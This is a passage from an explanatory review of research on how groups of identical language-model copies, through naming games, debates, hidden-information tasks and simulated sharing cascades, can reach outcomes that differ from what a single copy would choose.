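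On the evacuation task and two similar ones, copies of GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8 per cent of the time before discussion, 23 per cent after it, and 73 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. Groups of people improved from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent with discussion, and people with all the facts scored 60 per cent. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30 per cent after discussion, while single agents with full information averaged 81 per cent. The low scores before discussion partly reflect the design, because the researchers generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 rarely solved with partial information. The important comparison is therefore between groups after discussion and agents with all the facts.

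The copies failed mainly because each didn't mention the facts that only it had. Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and made every agent reveal all its facts in the first round. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4 to 93 per cent, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17 to 98 per cent. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, with accuracy reaching only 47 per cent on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Discussion also helped larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

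These results support the view that divided information can make a group of copies diverge from what a lone copy would conclude. They also show that the division alone does not determine the outcome, because the same copies with the same facts can do very badly or very well depending on how they talk. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran the tasks with a controller that tracks how confident the agents are and how much they disagree. The controller decides who speaks next and what to ask them, but it doesn't supply facts or answers. Groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro were right 8 per cent of the time before discussion and 43 per cent after taking turns to speak. With the best controllers they got every task right, compared with 95 per cent for agents that had all the facts but no discussion. The method takes a lot of computation, because it can involve trying out every possible next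 step before choosing one.

Li and colleagues also combined divided information with a special role by telling one copy in a group of four to disagree with the others. This raised accuracy from 23 to 49 per cent with GPT-4.1, perhaps because it stopped the group from agreeing too early, but lowered it from 89 to 31 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. As in the comparison of the two Claude models, the same arrangement had very different effects on different models.

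The problem persists with newer models and more realistic tasks. Park and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on problems from law, finance, medicine and software engineering. Dividing the key facts among a team lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points on average, compared with giving them all to one agent. When team members had to find their facts in longer documents, the rate fell by another 20 points.

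In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the agents no roles. All the agents ran on the same model, but each held a different part of the data for a computing problem, such as sorting a long list. The best of the three models tested succeeded 37 per cent of the time. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, even teams of two had success rates 15 to 49 per cent lower than a single agent with all the data.

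Liu and colleagues argue that their agents shared enough information but failed to combine it, whereas Li and colleagues found that agents could combine facts well once someone had mentioned them. The tasks may explain the difference. Once agents have mentioned all the facts about the bridge and the tunnel, the conclusion is easy, but sorting data from dozens of other agents takes a lot of careful work. In both cases the group does worse than the lone copy even though its members all have the same role, so divided information alone can make a group diverge from a lone copy.

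A group can also reach the same answer as a lone copy while disagreeing with it about the facts. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different parts of the information about a patient or a disaster, then tested their answer to a question and the record of the situation they produced together. Even when all the information was reliable, dividing it made the record about 34 per cent less accurate than with full information, but the answers only 7 to 12 per cent less accurate. Many questions depend on only a few facts, so mistakes about the others do not affect the answer. A study that compares only final answers may therefore miss much of the difference between a group and a lone copy.

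### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, varied the instructions while holding the task and the group's feedback constant. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to one another, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

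The game is hard for agents that all think alike. Suppose the target is 137. If all ten guess 13, the total is 130, too low, and if they all guess 14, it is 140, too high. Agents that always guess the same number as each other will go back and forth between 13 and 14 forever. To win, they have to make different guesses, such as seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules, a recommendation to guess the midpoint of the remaining range, and the history of their own guesses and the group's feedback. In the persona condition, each agent also got a character, such as a Serbian engineer who works on quantum computers and likes classical music. In the third condition, the agents got personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adapt their own guesses to complement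 them.

Riedl measured differences between the agents by testing whether some consistently guessed higher or lower than others, or changed their guesses at a different rate. Riedl measured coordination by looking for *synergy*, which is information that several agents' guesses provide together but not separately. For example, if you toss two coins, seeing only one gives you no information about whether they match, but you can work it out from seeing both.

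One test of synergy compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses do:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

Here V is the group's error, X₁ to X₁₀ are the ten agents' guesses (measured from an equal share of the target), and I is the amount of information one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the group's error helps predict what the group will do next in a way that the individual guesses, taken one at a time, do not account for. A second test looks for synergy between pairs of agents, and a third measures how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data to rule out patterns that would arise anyway.

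The plain groups showed synergy, but the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error no better than in the shuffled data. Riedl attributes the differences between these agents to chance and temporary drift.

Personas made the differences larger and more stable. Some agents used their characters to justify their guesses, and one cited its experience with cattle as a reason for starting near the middle. The choice of personas did not seem to matter. They may have worked just by giving the copies a way to differ. But the guesses of three agents still did not predict the group's next error.

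The agents who also had to think about the others differed the most, and theirs were the only groups in which three agents' guesses clearly predicted what the group would do next. Riedl concludes that this instruction turned a collection of agents into an integrated group. But significant synergy between pairs of agents appeared in only 18 per cent of these groups, compared with 37 per cent of the plain groups and 44 per cent of those with personas alone. Riedl also didn't test the instruction without personas, so it isn't clear whether it would have worked by itself.

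The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups won. Synergy alone did not predict success, but it helped more when the agents' guesses also carried overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as a sign that the agents were working toward the same goal.

The experiment supports part of the view, because different prompts made copies of one model behave in consistently different ways. It is weaker evidence about group attitudes, because the group produces the total of ten guesses, but it would be odd to call that total the group's belief.

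### Groups with no assigned roles

The plain groups also count against this view, because they showed synergy and sometimes won although nobody gave their members different roles, evidence or instructions. In Riedl's tests of four other models, between 64 and 89 per cent of the plain groups contained agents that differed significantly from one another. Plain groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60 per cent of their games. Ten agents that always made the same guess could win only if the target was a multiple of ten, so copies with identical instructions must have come to differ while they played.

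Chance probably started this divergence. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of winning by about half. Once two agents have guessed differently, their earlier guesses can lead them to keep guessing differently. Similar questions arise about naming games, in which large populations of copies without assigned roles can settle on a shared name for something.

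A defender of the view could reply, correctly, that the copies still differ only because their contexts differ. But nobody designed those contexts. They came from chance and from the copies' responses to a result they had produced together. If "context" includes everything that happens to the copies after they start, the view is compatible with the claim that interaction is enough. It is an alternative to that claim only if it means that someone must make the copies different at the beginning, and Riedl's plain groups are evidence that this isn't necessary.

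## The view that interaction among identical copies is enough

Copies of one model can start with the same weights, the same instructions and no assigned roles, and still settle as a group on something that a copy working alone doesn't favor. According to the third view, interaction is enough to cause this. Each copy responds to what the others say, and its response becomes part of what they see next. A tendency that never shows in a copy's first answer can then build up over many exchanges.

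The members of Riedl's plain groups came to differ while they played, which gives this view some support, but the sum of ten guesses isn't much like a preference. A better test is a game in which the copies choose between equally good words, because the quality of the words can't explain a consistent lean towards one of them.

### The naming game

In a *naming game*, players try to agree on a word with nobody in charge. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the game as a minimal model of how a population builds a shared vocabulary through negotiation between pairs. Researchers have run it with simple computer programs and with people, and whole groups came to use the same word although each player dealt with only one partner at a time.

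Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with copies of a language model. It works like this:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they don't, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both words, the result and the points. It holds the last five rounds the agent has played, so the oldest one drops out when a new one comes in.
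5. The program picks another pair, and so on.

The memory is part of the agent's prompt and is the only way the other agents can affect it. The prompt tells the agent to get as many points as it can, given what the other player does, so each agent has a reason to match its current partner. The prompt doesn't mention a group, explain how the program chooses partners, or instruct the agents to reach a general agreement.

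### Neutral agents in groups that lean

Ashery and colleagues used groups of 24 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. With ten letters to choose from, groups of all four models reached agreement. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 population rounds, each consisting of as many pairings as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed.

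Agreement alone doesn't show that a group tends to favour a particular option. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether consensus in naming games among 24 copies of GPT-4o reflects reasoning, bias or chance. If two words are equally attractive, one can get ahead by chance and then win because agents copy it. To detect a tendency, researchers have to run many groups and see whether the same word keeps winning.

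They also have to check that the individual agents don't already prefer that word. In some cases they do. When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose "A", and so did the groups. The researchers therefore tested single agents with empty memories, asking each model thousands of times to choose between Q and M. They counted a model as neutral if an exact binomial test, at the 5 per cent level, couldn't distinguish its answers from coin tosses. All four models passed. They then ran 40 groups of each model:

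| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

The result for Claude is weak, because forty coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. Claude's groups would themselves pass the test for neutrality. The Llama results are much clearer. With 10,000 answers (5,000 for Llama 3), the test would almost certainly have detected a preference as large as 53 to 47, though a model that passed could still have a smaller one. Llama 3's single agents, if anything, chose M slightly less often than Q.

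The bias toward M comes from how the agents respond to their memories. Ashery and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1, an agent that matched its partner in the first round chose the same word again 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that did not match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Neither habit favors one word much, and agents still chose M about half the time in the second round. By the third round they chose it 56 per cent of the time.

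The cause is an asymmetry in how the model handles mixed experiences. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then plays Q and meets M, goes back to M in the third round 85 per cent of the time. An agent that plays Q and meets M, then plays M and meets Q, goes back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This difference appears only once an agent has a memory of playing with others, and each extra choice of M makes the next agent more likely to meet M.

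A group's lean can be strong enough to undo an existing agreement. Ashery and colleagues started some groups with memories that contained only one of the letters, then added committed agents, which always used the other. In Llama 3 groups that had agreed on Q, committed agents moved everyone to M when they made up only 2 per cent of the group. In Llama 2 groups that had agreed on M, they had to make up 67 per cent to overturn the agreement. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

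### Did the models already know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that these results may not show anything new arising in the group. Researchers have written a lot about naming games, so a model may recognize the game from its training data and reproduce the known outcome. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that in the classic game, players who match delete all their other words, which mechanically makes further matches more likely.

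*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that training data can spoil some experiments of this kind but defends the finding that the dynamics differ from model to model. The experiment itself also answers some of the criticism, since the language-model agents don't delete anything and remember failures as well as successes. Both of Barrie and Törnberg's explanations concern why a group agrees at all, but the puzzling result is that it keeps agreeing on the same word. Deleting unsuccessful words would help Q as much as M. An agent that knew how naming games end still wouldn't know which letter to pick, and Ashery and colleagues found similar biases with pairs of random character strings, which are unlikely to appear in any account of the game.

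Whether a group can diverge from a lone copy also depends little on where the agents' habits came from, since all of a model's habits come from training. If copies have learned from descriptions of naming games to imitate successful partners, and this leads them to a word that a lone copy doesn't favor, the group has still diverged from the lone model.

### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

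Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested many more cases in the follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B (part of its Qwen family), and gave the agents eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young". The agents only had to match each other's word, so the results don't directly show how a model would treat old or young people.

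Running thousands of games with live models would have been too expensive, so the researchers first measured how a single agent behaves in every situation the game can produce. A round can go four ways, because each of the two players chooses one of two words. An agent remembers up to five rounds, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the researchers read off the probability that the model would choose each word. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size.

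The shortcut seems accurate. In an earlier version with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked Phi-4's probabilities against its actual answers for 64 memories. The two differed significantly for only four memories, about as many as expected by chance. The simulated groups also closely matched groups of live agents.

For each model and word pair, Flint and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with 24 agents and compared the winning words with the first choices of agents with empty memories. They found three patterns, each of which occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o:

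- **Amplified preference.** Single agents choosing between "American" and "Mexican" already lean towards "Mexican", and groups settle on it more often than that lean would suggest.
- **Created preference.** Single agents are neutral between "White" and "African", but groups lean towards "African".
- **Reversed preference.** Single agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups tend to settle on "gay".

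"Neutral" here means that a single agent chooses each word between roughly 49 and 51 per cent of the time.

Amplification is to be expected, because players in the classic naming game who have a fixed preference for one word also end up agreeing on it more often than they would choose it alone. But a group in the classic game can't develop a preference its players lack or reverse one they have, because each player's preference stays the same whatever happens in the game. A language model's preference can change with its memory, so the word it prefers at the start may not be the one it prefers after a few mixed rounds.

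The first choices are also a poor guide to which word a group will settle on. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behave almost identically, yet groups of Phi-4 and QwQ settle on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Llama groups are the most extreme, settling on the same word in nearly every game, while GPT-4o groups lean only mildly at this size. Phi-4 groups come closest to the classic game, but even they depart strongly from it on five of the eleven pairs.

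This is good evidence that copies with the same instructions can shift away from the lone model in both strength and direction. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to the same memories.

### Why the size of the group matters

Groups lean more strongly toward one word as the number of agents grows. When GPT-4o groups choose between "White" and "African", groups of three settle on "African" 60 per cent of the time, groups of ten 72 per cent, groups of 100 98 per cent, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Flint and colleagues found the same pattern for all the models and word pairs. Beyond a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word.

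That size varies widely. Two Llama agents are enough to make the choice between "short" and "tall" certain, while QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" remain somewhat unpredictable until they have around 10,000 members. Group size can also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent and very small groups prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". Someone who tested one Llama agent, or even a group of four, would therefore have wrongly predicted the preference of a group of ten.

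Chance explains most of this. In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can put one word into nearly everyone's memory, and the group settles on it before the agents' responses to mixed memories have much effect. Since those early matches depend on first choices, the result tends to reflect what single agents prefer. In a large group, lucky matches for one word largely cancel out those for the other, so the group stays mixed for longer and the small asymmetries in how agents respond have time to add up.

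Large groups of Llama agents often fail to agree when choosing between "less" and "more" or between "old" and "young". *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* also cites experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in which agents could agree on an arbitrary choice only if the group was below a certain size. Flint and colleagues note that those agents could see the state of the whole group, which is quite different from a series of pairwise meetings.

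There is also some doubt about whether to call a very large group's agreement a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) counts a convention as a norm only if repeated runs could have ended differently, as people could have agreed to drive on the other side of the road. This excludes agreements whose outcome is certain, yet the group shifts furthest from the lone model in these cases.

### A small model of the process

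A group can move away from what its members first prefer. Suppose a large group of identical agents has to choose between A and B. In each round, every agent looks at the latest choices of two others, picked at random. It copies those choices if they match and otherwise picks A with probability 0.6.

Let x be the share of agents currently choosing A. An agent sees two As with probability x², and then it chooses A. It sees one A and one B with probability 2x(1 − x), and then it chooses A six times in ten. The new share is

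x² + 0.6 × 2x(1 − x) = 1.2x − 0.2x².

This equals x + 0.2x(1 − x), so the share of A rises in every round unless it is already 0 or 1. The share of agents choosing A develops as follows:

| Round | Starting at 50% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 74% | 65% |
| 10 | 89% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 98% |

Both groups end up at 100 per cent A. If a lone agent picks A half the time, the group has created a preference, and if a lone agent picks A only 40 per cent of the time, the group has reversed its members' preference. The slight lean towards A exists only in agents that see a disagreement, so asking a lone agent for its first answer would not reveal it.

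The number of agents also matters. With 10,000 agents, chance typically moves the share by about half a percentage point in the first round, compared with the five points that A gains on average. With ten agents, chance typically moves it by around 16 points, and B still wins about one game in ten from an even start. If the agents had no lean and picked A half the time when the others differed, a very large group would hardly move from its starting point, while a small one would still drift into agreement, on A as often as on B.

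The starting point can also matter. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) studies a closely related model, in which people meet in small groups, adopt the majority's opinion and break ties according to a shared prejudice. With groups of two, its formula is the same as the one above. With groups of four, the outcome depends on initial support. If ties go to A six times in ten, a large population ends up at 100 per cent A when it starts with more than about 43 per cent support for A, and at 100 per cent B when it starts with less. Interaction among identical agents can reverse a preference, but whether it does depends on exactly how they respond.

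### The mean-field equation

Flint and colleagues explain their results with the same kind of equation. It is a *mean-field* equation, which describes only the averages and leaves out the randomness of individual meetings. The approximation becomes accurate as the group gets very large.

In the small model, an agent's situation was just A or B. In the naming game it is one of the 1,365 memories. Let x_k be the share of agents that have memory k. Then

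dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

The first term is the loss of agents whose memory changes when they play another round. The second term is the gain, which sums over every possible meeting between an agent with memory i and a partner with memory j, weighting each meeting by how common the two memories are and by P_k(i, j), the probability that the first agent leaves with memory k. These probabilities follow directly from the measured response curve.

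The small model fits the same form if i and j stand for the two choices an agent sees and k for its own next choice. The probability of ending up with A is then 1 for two As, 0.6 for one of each and 0 for two Bs, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −x + 1.2x − 0.2x² = 0.2x(1 − x).

The group stops changing when gains and losses balance. In the naming game, this usually happens only when every agent's memory is full of the same word. Even then, the agreement can last only if agents then always choose that word, because occasionally trying the other one would keep producing exceptions.

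Flint and colleagues worked out which agreements survive a small disturbance. Sometimes only one does. In the two-neighbor model, if a few agents choose B while most choose A, B soon disappears, but if a few choose A while most choose B, A spreads. In other cases, such as the version with groups of four, both agreements are stable, and where the group starts determines which one it reaches. For Llama's choice between "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, which explains why large groups never settle.

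The equation describes groups in which any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the measured probabilities to study agents that meet only their neighbors in a network, which is closer to how most organizations work.

### Biased consensus in debates

The naming game rewards agents for matching. Do copies also shift when agreement isn't rewarded? *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies debates in which all the agents first answer alone. In each later round, they see the others' latest answers and update their own.

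Okawa describes these debates with a model that physicists use for magnets, in which many small parts tend to line up with one another. Let m be the average answer, from −1 if everyone picks B to +1 if everyone picks A. In simplified form, the next average is

m(next) = tanh[(λzm + h)/T].

Here λ is conformity, or how strongly an agent follows each of the others, z is the number of others it sees, h is its own bias and T is the temperature. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and 1. If there is no bias, each round therefore multiplies a small majority by about λz/T. The majority fades if λz/T is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The point where λz/T equals 1 is called the *conformity threshold*.

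For example, let λz be 0.5 and h be 0.02. At temperature 1, λz/T is 0.5, which is below the threshold. An agent alone picks A 51 per cent of the time, and the group settles at 52 per cent. At temperature 0.25, λz/T is 2, which is above the threshold. An agent alone picks A 54 per cent of the time, and the group settles at about 98 per cent. Most of the group's change comes from the agents' influence on one another, since the lower temperature moves an agent alone by only three percentage points.

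The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In a group of eleven, chance makes the rise steep but gradual.

Okawa tested the theory on two tasks without a right answer. In one, agents chose between two meaningless symbols, and in the other they assigned a job to Jane or John. As predicted, a weak bias in single agents could become near-unanimity in groups at low temperatures, and higher temperatures weakened the effect. But when Okawa estimated conformity from the debates about Jane and John, it was positive for DeepSeek and Llama and negative for the GPT models, suggesting that the GPT models tended to move away from the majority. The theory doesn't predict that conformity would amplify a bias in such models, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano also reached a biased consensus at low temperatures.

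Low temperature makes the results harder to interpret because it makes even a lone agent more consistent. A model that prefers A by 60 to 40 at temperature 1 will pick A about 98 per cent of the time at 0.1, so near-unanimity at that temperature need not come from the debate. The change in answers between the first round, when agents answer alone, and the last round is better evidence of the effect of interaction.

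Okawa did find such changes in more realistic tasks. In one experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano acted as financial advisers and proposed ways to invest $10,000. In another, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether an answer from GPT-3.5 or one from GPT-4 was better. At low temperatures, the advisers converged on portfolios concentrated in US investments within one or two rounds of discussion, and the judges converged just as quickly on answers from their own model. The judges also agreed less often with human raters at low temperatures. The advisers' returns were worse too, but Okawa measured them over only about five weeks, so luck may explain much of the difference.

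Discussion can also change moral judgments in pairs and groups of three, but agents that exchange arguments may influence one another differently from agents that see only each other's answers.

### Mixing different agents

Okawa found that groups combining GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek agents reached a weaker consensus than groups whose three agents all ran on the same model. On a scale where −1 and +1 are unanimity for either option, average results ranged from about −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups and from about −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. If differences between members caused the shift, one would expect it to be larger in the mixed groups.

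According to the theory, this happens because differences among agents smooth the transition. Identical agents all become sensitive to the majority at the same point, so they shift together. If some agents need more influence than others before they shift, the group responds more gradually and can stop at partial agreement.

Running agents at different temperatures has a similar effect, even when they all share the same weights. Okawa compared groups at a single temperature with groups in which two agents ran at 1.4, two at 1.5 and two at 1.6. The mixed groups made less biased investment proposals, and a similar mixture of ten agents made less biased judgments. So in these debates, being identical made copies more likely to shift away from how the model behaves alone.

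But mixing models doesn't always lead to compromise. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play a naming game together, the group adopts the stronger model's word. Language models tend to repeat the majority of what is in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly, so a large model can keep using its own word while the others switch to it.

### Are the copies still identical?

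As with Riedl's groups, someone who attributes the group's behavior entirely to context can object that these copies aren't really identical. In the naming game, each agent soon has its own memory, and the program shuffles the order of the words in each prompt.

Here too, nobody assigned the differences to produce a result. The shuffling treats both words equally, so over many rounds it can't push the group towards one of them. The random pairing doesn't favor a word either. The memories come to favor one, but only because of what the agents have said. M wins because of how the copies respond to mixed memories, which is the same in every agent. Differences in memory may be needed to start the effect, but they don't determine its direction.

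This objection is even weaker when applied to the debates. If every agent sees all the others' answers, any two agents' prompts list almost the same answers, except that each leaves out the agent's own. Eleven agents with nearly the same context can still move together from a slight lean to a near-unanimous answer.

Another objection is that the result was already present in the single model, since Flint and colleagues could predict the groups' behavior from one agent's responses. That would make the shift predictable, but it wouldn't show that the lone model favors the winning word when it answers first.

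### By the end, everyone agrees with the group

A lone Llama model prefers "straight", so a group of Llama agents that settles on "gay" has shifted from that preference. This isn't strict divergence, because by the end every member uses the winning word. Flint and colleagues count a game as settled only when at least 98 per cent of recent meetings have been matches, so their method nearly guarantees that the members agree with the group. A debate that ends in a near-unanimous vote isn't strict divergence either, because nearly all the members agree with the result.

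The members now accept "gay", though most would have answered "straight" at first. If someone cleared an agent's memory, it would go back to preferring "straight", but that shows what a fresh copy would say, not what this agent accepts now. A person who has changed their mind after a discussion doesn't secretly hold their old opinion just because they would return to it if they forgot the discussion.

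It's also possible that neither the group nor its members prefer the winning word. An agent in a naming game gets points for matching, so it may choose a word only because it expects its partner to choose it, as a driver in Britain keeps left without thinking the left is better. The prompts make this more likely because they ask the model what "Player 1" should do, not what it prefers itself. The debates are closer to ordinary judgments, since an adviser who recommends a portfolio or a judge who picks the better answer is at least supposed to be giving an opinion. But in the debates too, the members come to share the group's final opinion. Identical copies can therefore lead one another to a position that none would have taken alone, but these experiments don't show a group holding a position that its members reject at the time.

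## The view that the group's result was already in the single model

Flint and colleagues measured how one agent in a naming game responds to each possible memory, then calculated what a thousand agents would do without needing to run a thousand live ones. According to the fourth view, the result of any group of copies similarly follows from how a single instance responds to each situation, even if it surprises us, so everything the group holds was already latent in its members.

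The argument for this view starts from the fact that an instance's weights and context fix the probability of each answer it can give, and other instances can influence it only by changing its context. Someone who knew these probabilities for every context, and knew who sees whose messages, could work out how likely each outcome is for the group. Good experimental evidence supports this part of the view. It is less clear that the copies therefore had the group's attitude all along.

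### Predicting how a post spreads

It is hard to measure how a person responds to every social situation, partly because people may behave differently in a laboratory. With a language model, researchers can describe a situation in a prompt and ask fresh instances the same question hundreds of times. Baumann and Starnini did this for a simulated social network whose users are all copies of Mistral 7B, a small model with public weights.

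In the prompt, the agent is a user who tries to maximize engagement. It is given a post and the number of accounts it follows that support the post (m of k), and it answers yes or no to whether it will share the post too. It has no memory and doesn't see what the other agents have written. The four posts are short political statements: two on migration, one on defunding the police, and one saying that everybody should have the right to own a gun.

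A cascade starts with some randomly chosen agents that have already shared the post. In each round, the program prompts every agent with newly sharing contacts to decide whether to share it too. An agent that declines gets another chance if more of its contacts share. Sharing can't be undone. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

To predict the cascades, Baumann and Starnini gave the same prompt to single agents, 200 times for each combination of m and k. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post. This gave them f(m, k), the probability that an agent with k contacts shares when asked at a moment when m of them have shared. Since an agent can get several chances, the probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have is

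F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.2 after one contact has shared, 0.3 after a second and 0.4 after a third. Each time, it is more likely to decline than to share, but the probability that it has shared by the end is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 66 per cent.

Baumann and Starnini then compared cascades among 1,000 live agents with simulations that replaced each agent with a random draw from the measured probabilities. Two kinds of network linked agents at random, with an average of two or five contacts each. A third had a few hubs with far more contacts than the other agents. The simulations closely matched the live cascades, including the number of initial sharers a post needed to reach half the network. Mean-field equations, which require no simulation, also predicted the cascades well. The post about the police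 and, to a lesser extent, the one about limiting migration spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Baumann and Starnini point out that this match is to be expected. An agent in the network gets exactly the prompt they measured, and nothing else can affect its answer. The study's more informative result came when they left something out of the measurement.

### Incomplete measurements

An agent shares a post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts have shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts have. The fraction is one fifth in both cases, so a study that recorded only the fraction would group them together.

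Baumann and Starnini tested how much this matters by averaging the response over all the numbers of contacts that occur in a network, counting each number once regardless of how many agents had it. In the network with hubs, most agents have three to five contacts. Only 11 per cent have ten or more, but those agents carried 94 per cent of the weight in the average. These agents also share when a smaller fraction of their contacts has done so. The averaged response therefore predicted that a post could take over the network from almost no initial sharers, while the full measurements showed that it would need 4 to 13 per cent of the agents to share it initially.

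The gun post produced the opposite error in the sparsest network. An agent with three contacts, one of whom has shared this post, shares it 82 per cent of the time, but the average gives 45 per cent. The average therefore failed to predict a cascade that grew from under 2 per cent of the agents to about 73 per cent. Since the error can go either way, no single correction would fix it.

Averages can mislead when agents' responses are not proportional to what they see. Suppose an agent that sees a fraction x of the others share a post does so itself with probability x². If half the agents see 0.2 and half see 0.8, then 34 per cent of them share on average. A prediction based only on the average fraction, 0.5, would be 25 per cent. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, finds that replacing each agent with a simple formula works best when all the agents respond to the same population-wide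 figure, such as the inflation rate. The error then shrinks as the group grows, but it may not shrink at all when agents respond to their own neighbors.

Predictions are also harder when agents exchange arguments. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), groups of 32 agents discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own persona and a mix of friendly and unfriendly contacts. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts an agent's next opinion from its contacts' opinions and its own leaning. On a score where guessing gets 50 per cent, the formula got 75 to 86 per cent when it was given everyone's current opinion, but only 61 to 77 per cent when it had to predict the whole discussion from the first opinions. The main tests used small models. In a further test with 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4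 Flash, the formula got 80 to 82 per cent from current opinions and 67 to 70 per cent from first opinions.

The formula was better at predicting which kinds of outcome would occur. Its predicted shares of groups that reached agreement, stayed split or switched sides were off by about three to five percentage points on average, although it exaggerated how often individual agents went back and forth. The reverse can also happen. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalyzed 9,455 of these discussions. Information about contacts' opinions improved predictions about individual agents in all 16 settings, but how much it helped predict the group's average opinion varied by setting. A mistake about one agent changes what the simulated agents around it see in the next round, so small errors can build up.

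These studies support a qualified version of the claim that the group's result follows from its members' responses. The responses have to cover everything in the agents' contexts that affects their answers, and even a small error in the response curve may give the wrong result for the group.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured a simpler response. Half the agents in a group start with one meaningless label and half with another. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the other agents and their labels, and asks which label it wants to support. The prompt offers no reward for agreeing. The agents have no memory, and the program keeps swapping the labels at random so that a preference for one letter cancels out.

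For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first label was close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

Here m is the first label's lead, from −1 if no agent supports it to +1 if all do, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*. If 60 of 100 agents support the label, m is 0.2. With β at 1, an agent then picks the label about 60 per cent of the time, roughly as if it had copied one of the others at random. The figure is 77 per cent if β is 3 and 55 per cent if β is 0.5. β works like λz/T in Okawa's model, so majorities tend to grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

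For most of the models, β falls as the group gets larger. Complete agreement also requires a higher β in a larger group, because each agent dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)) even when everyone else agrees. To keep the expected number of dissenters to about one, β must be at least half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. Miscounting long lists probably doesn't explain the fall in β, because the models' performance on simple counting tasks did not vary much with length.

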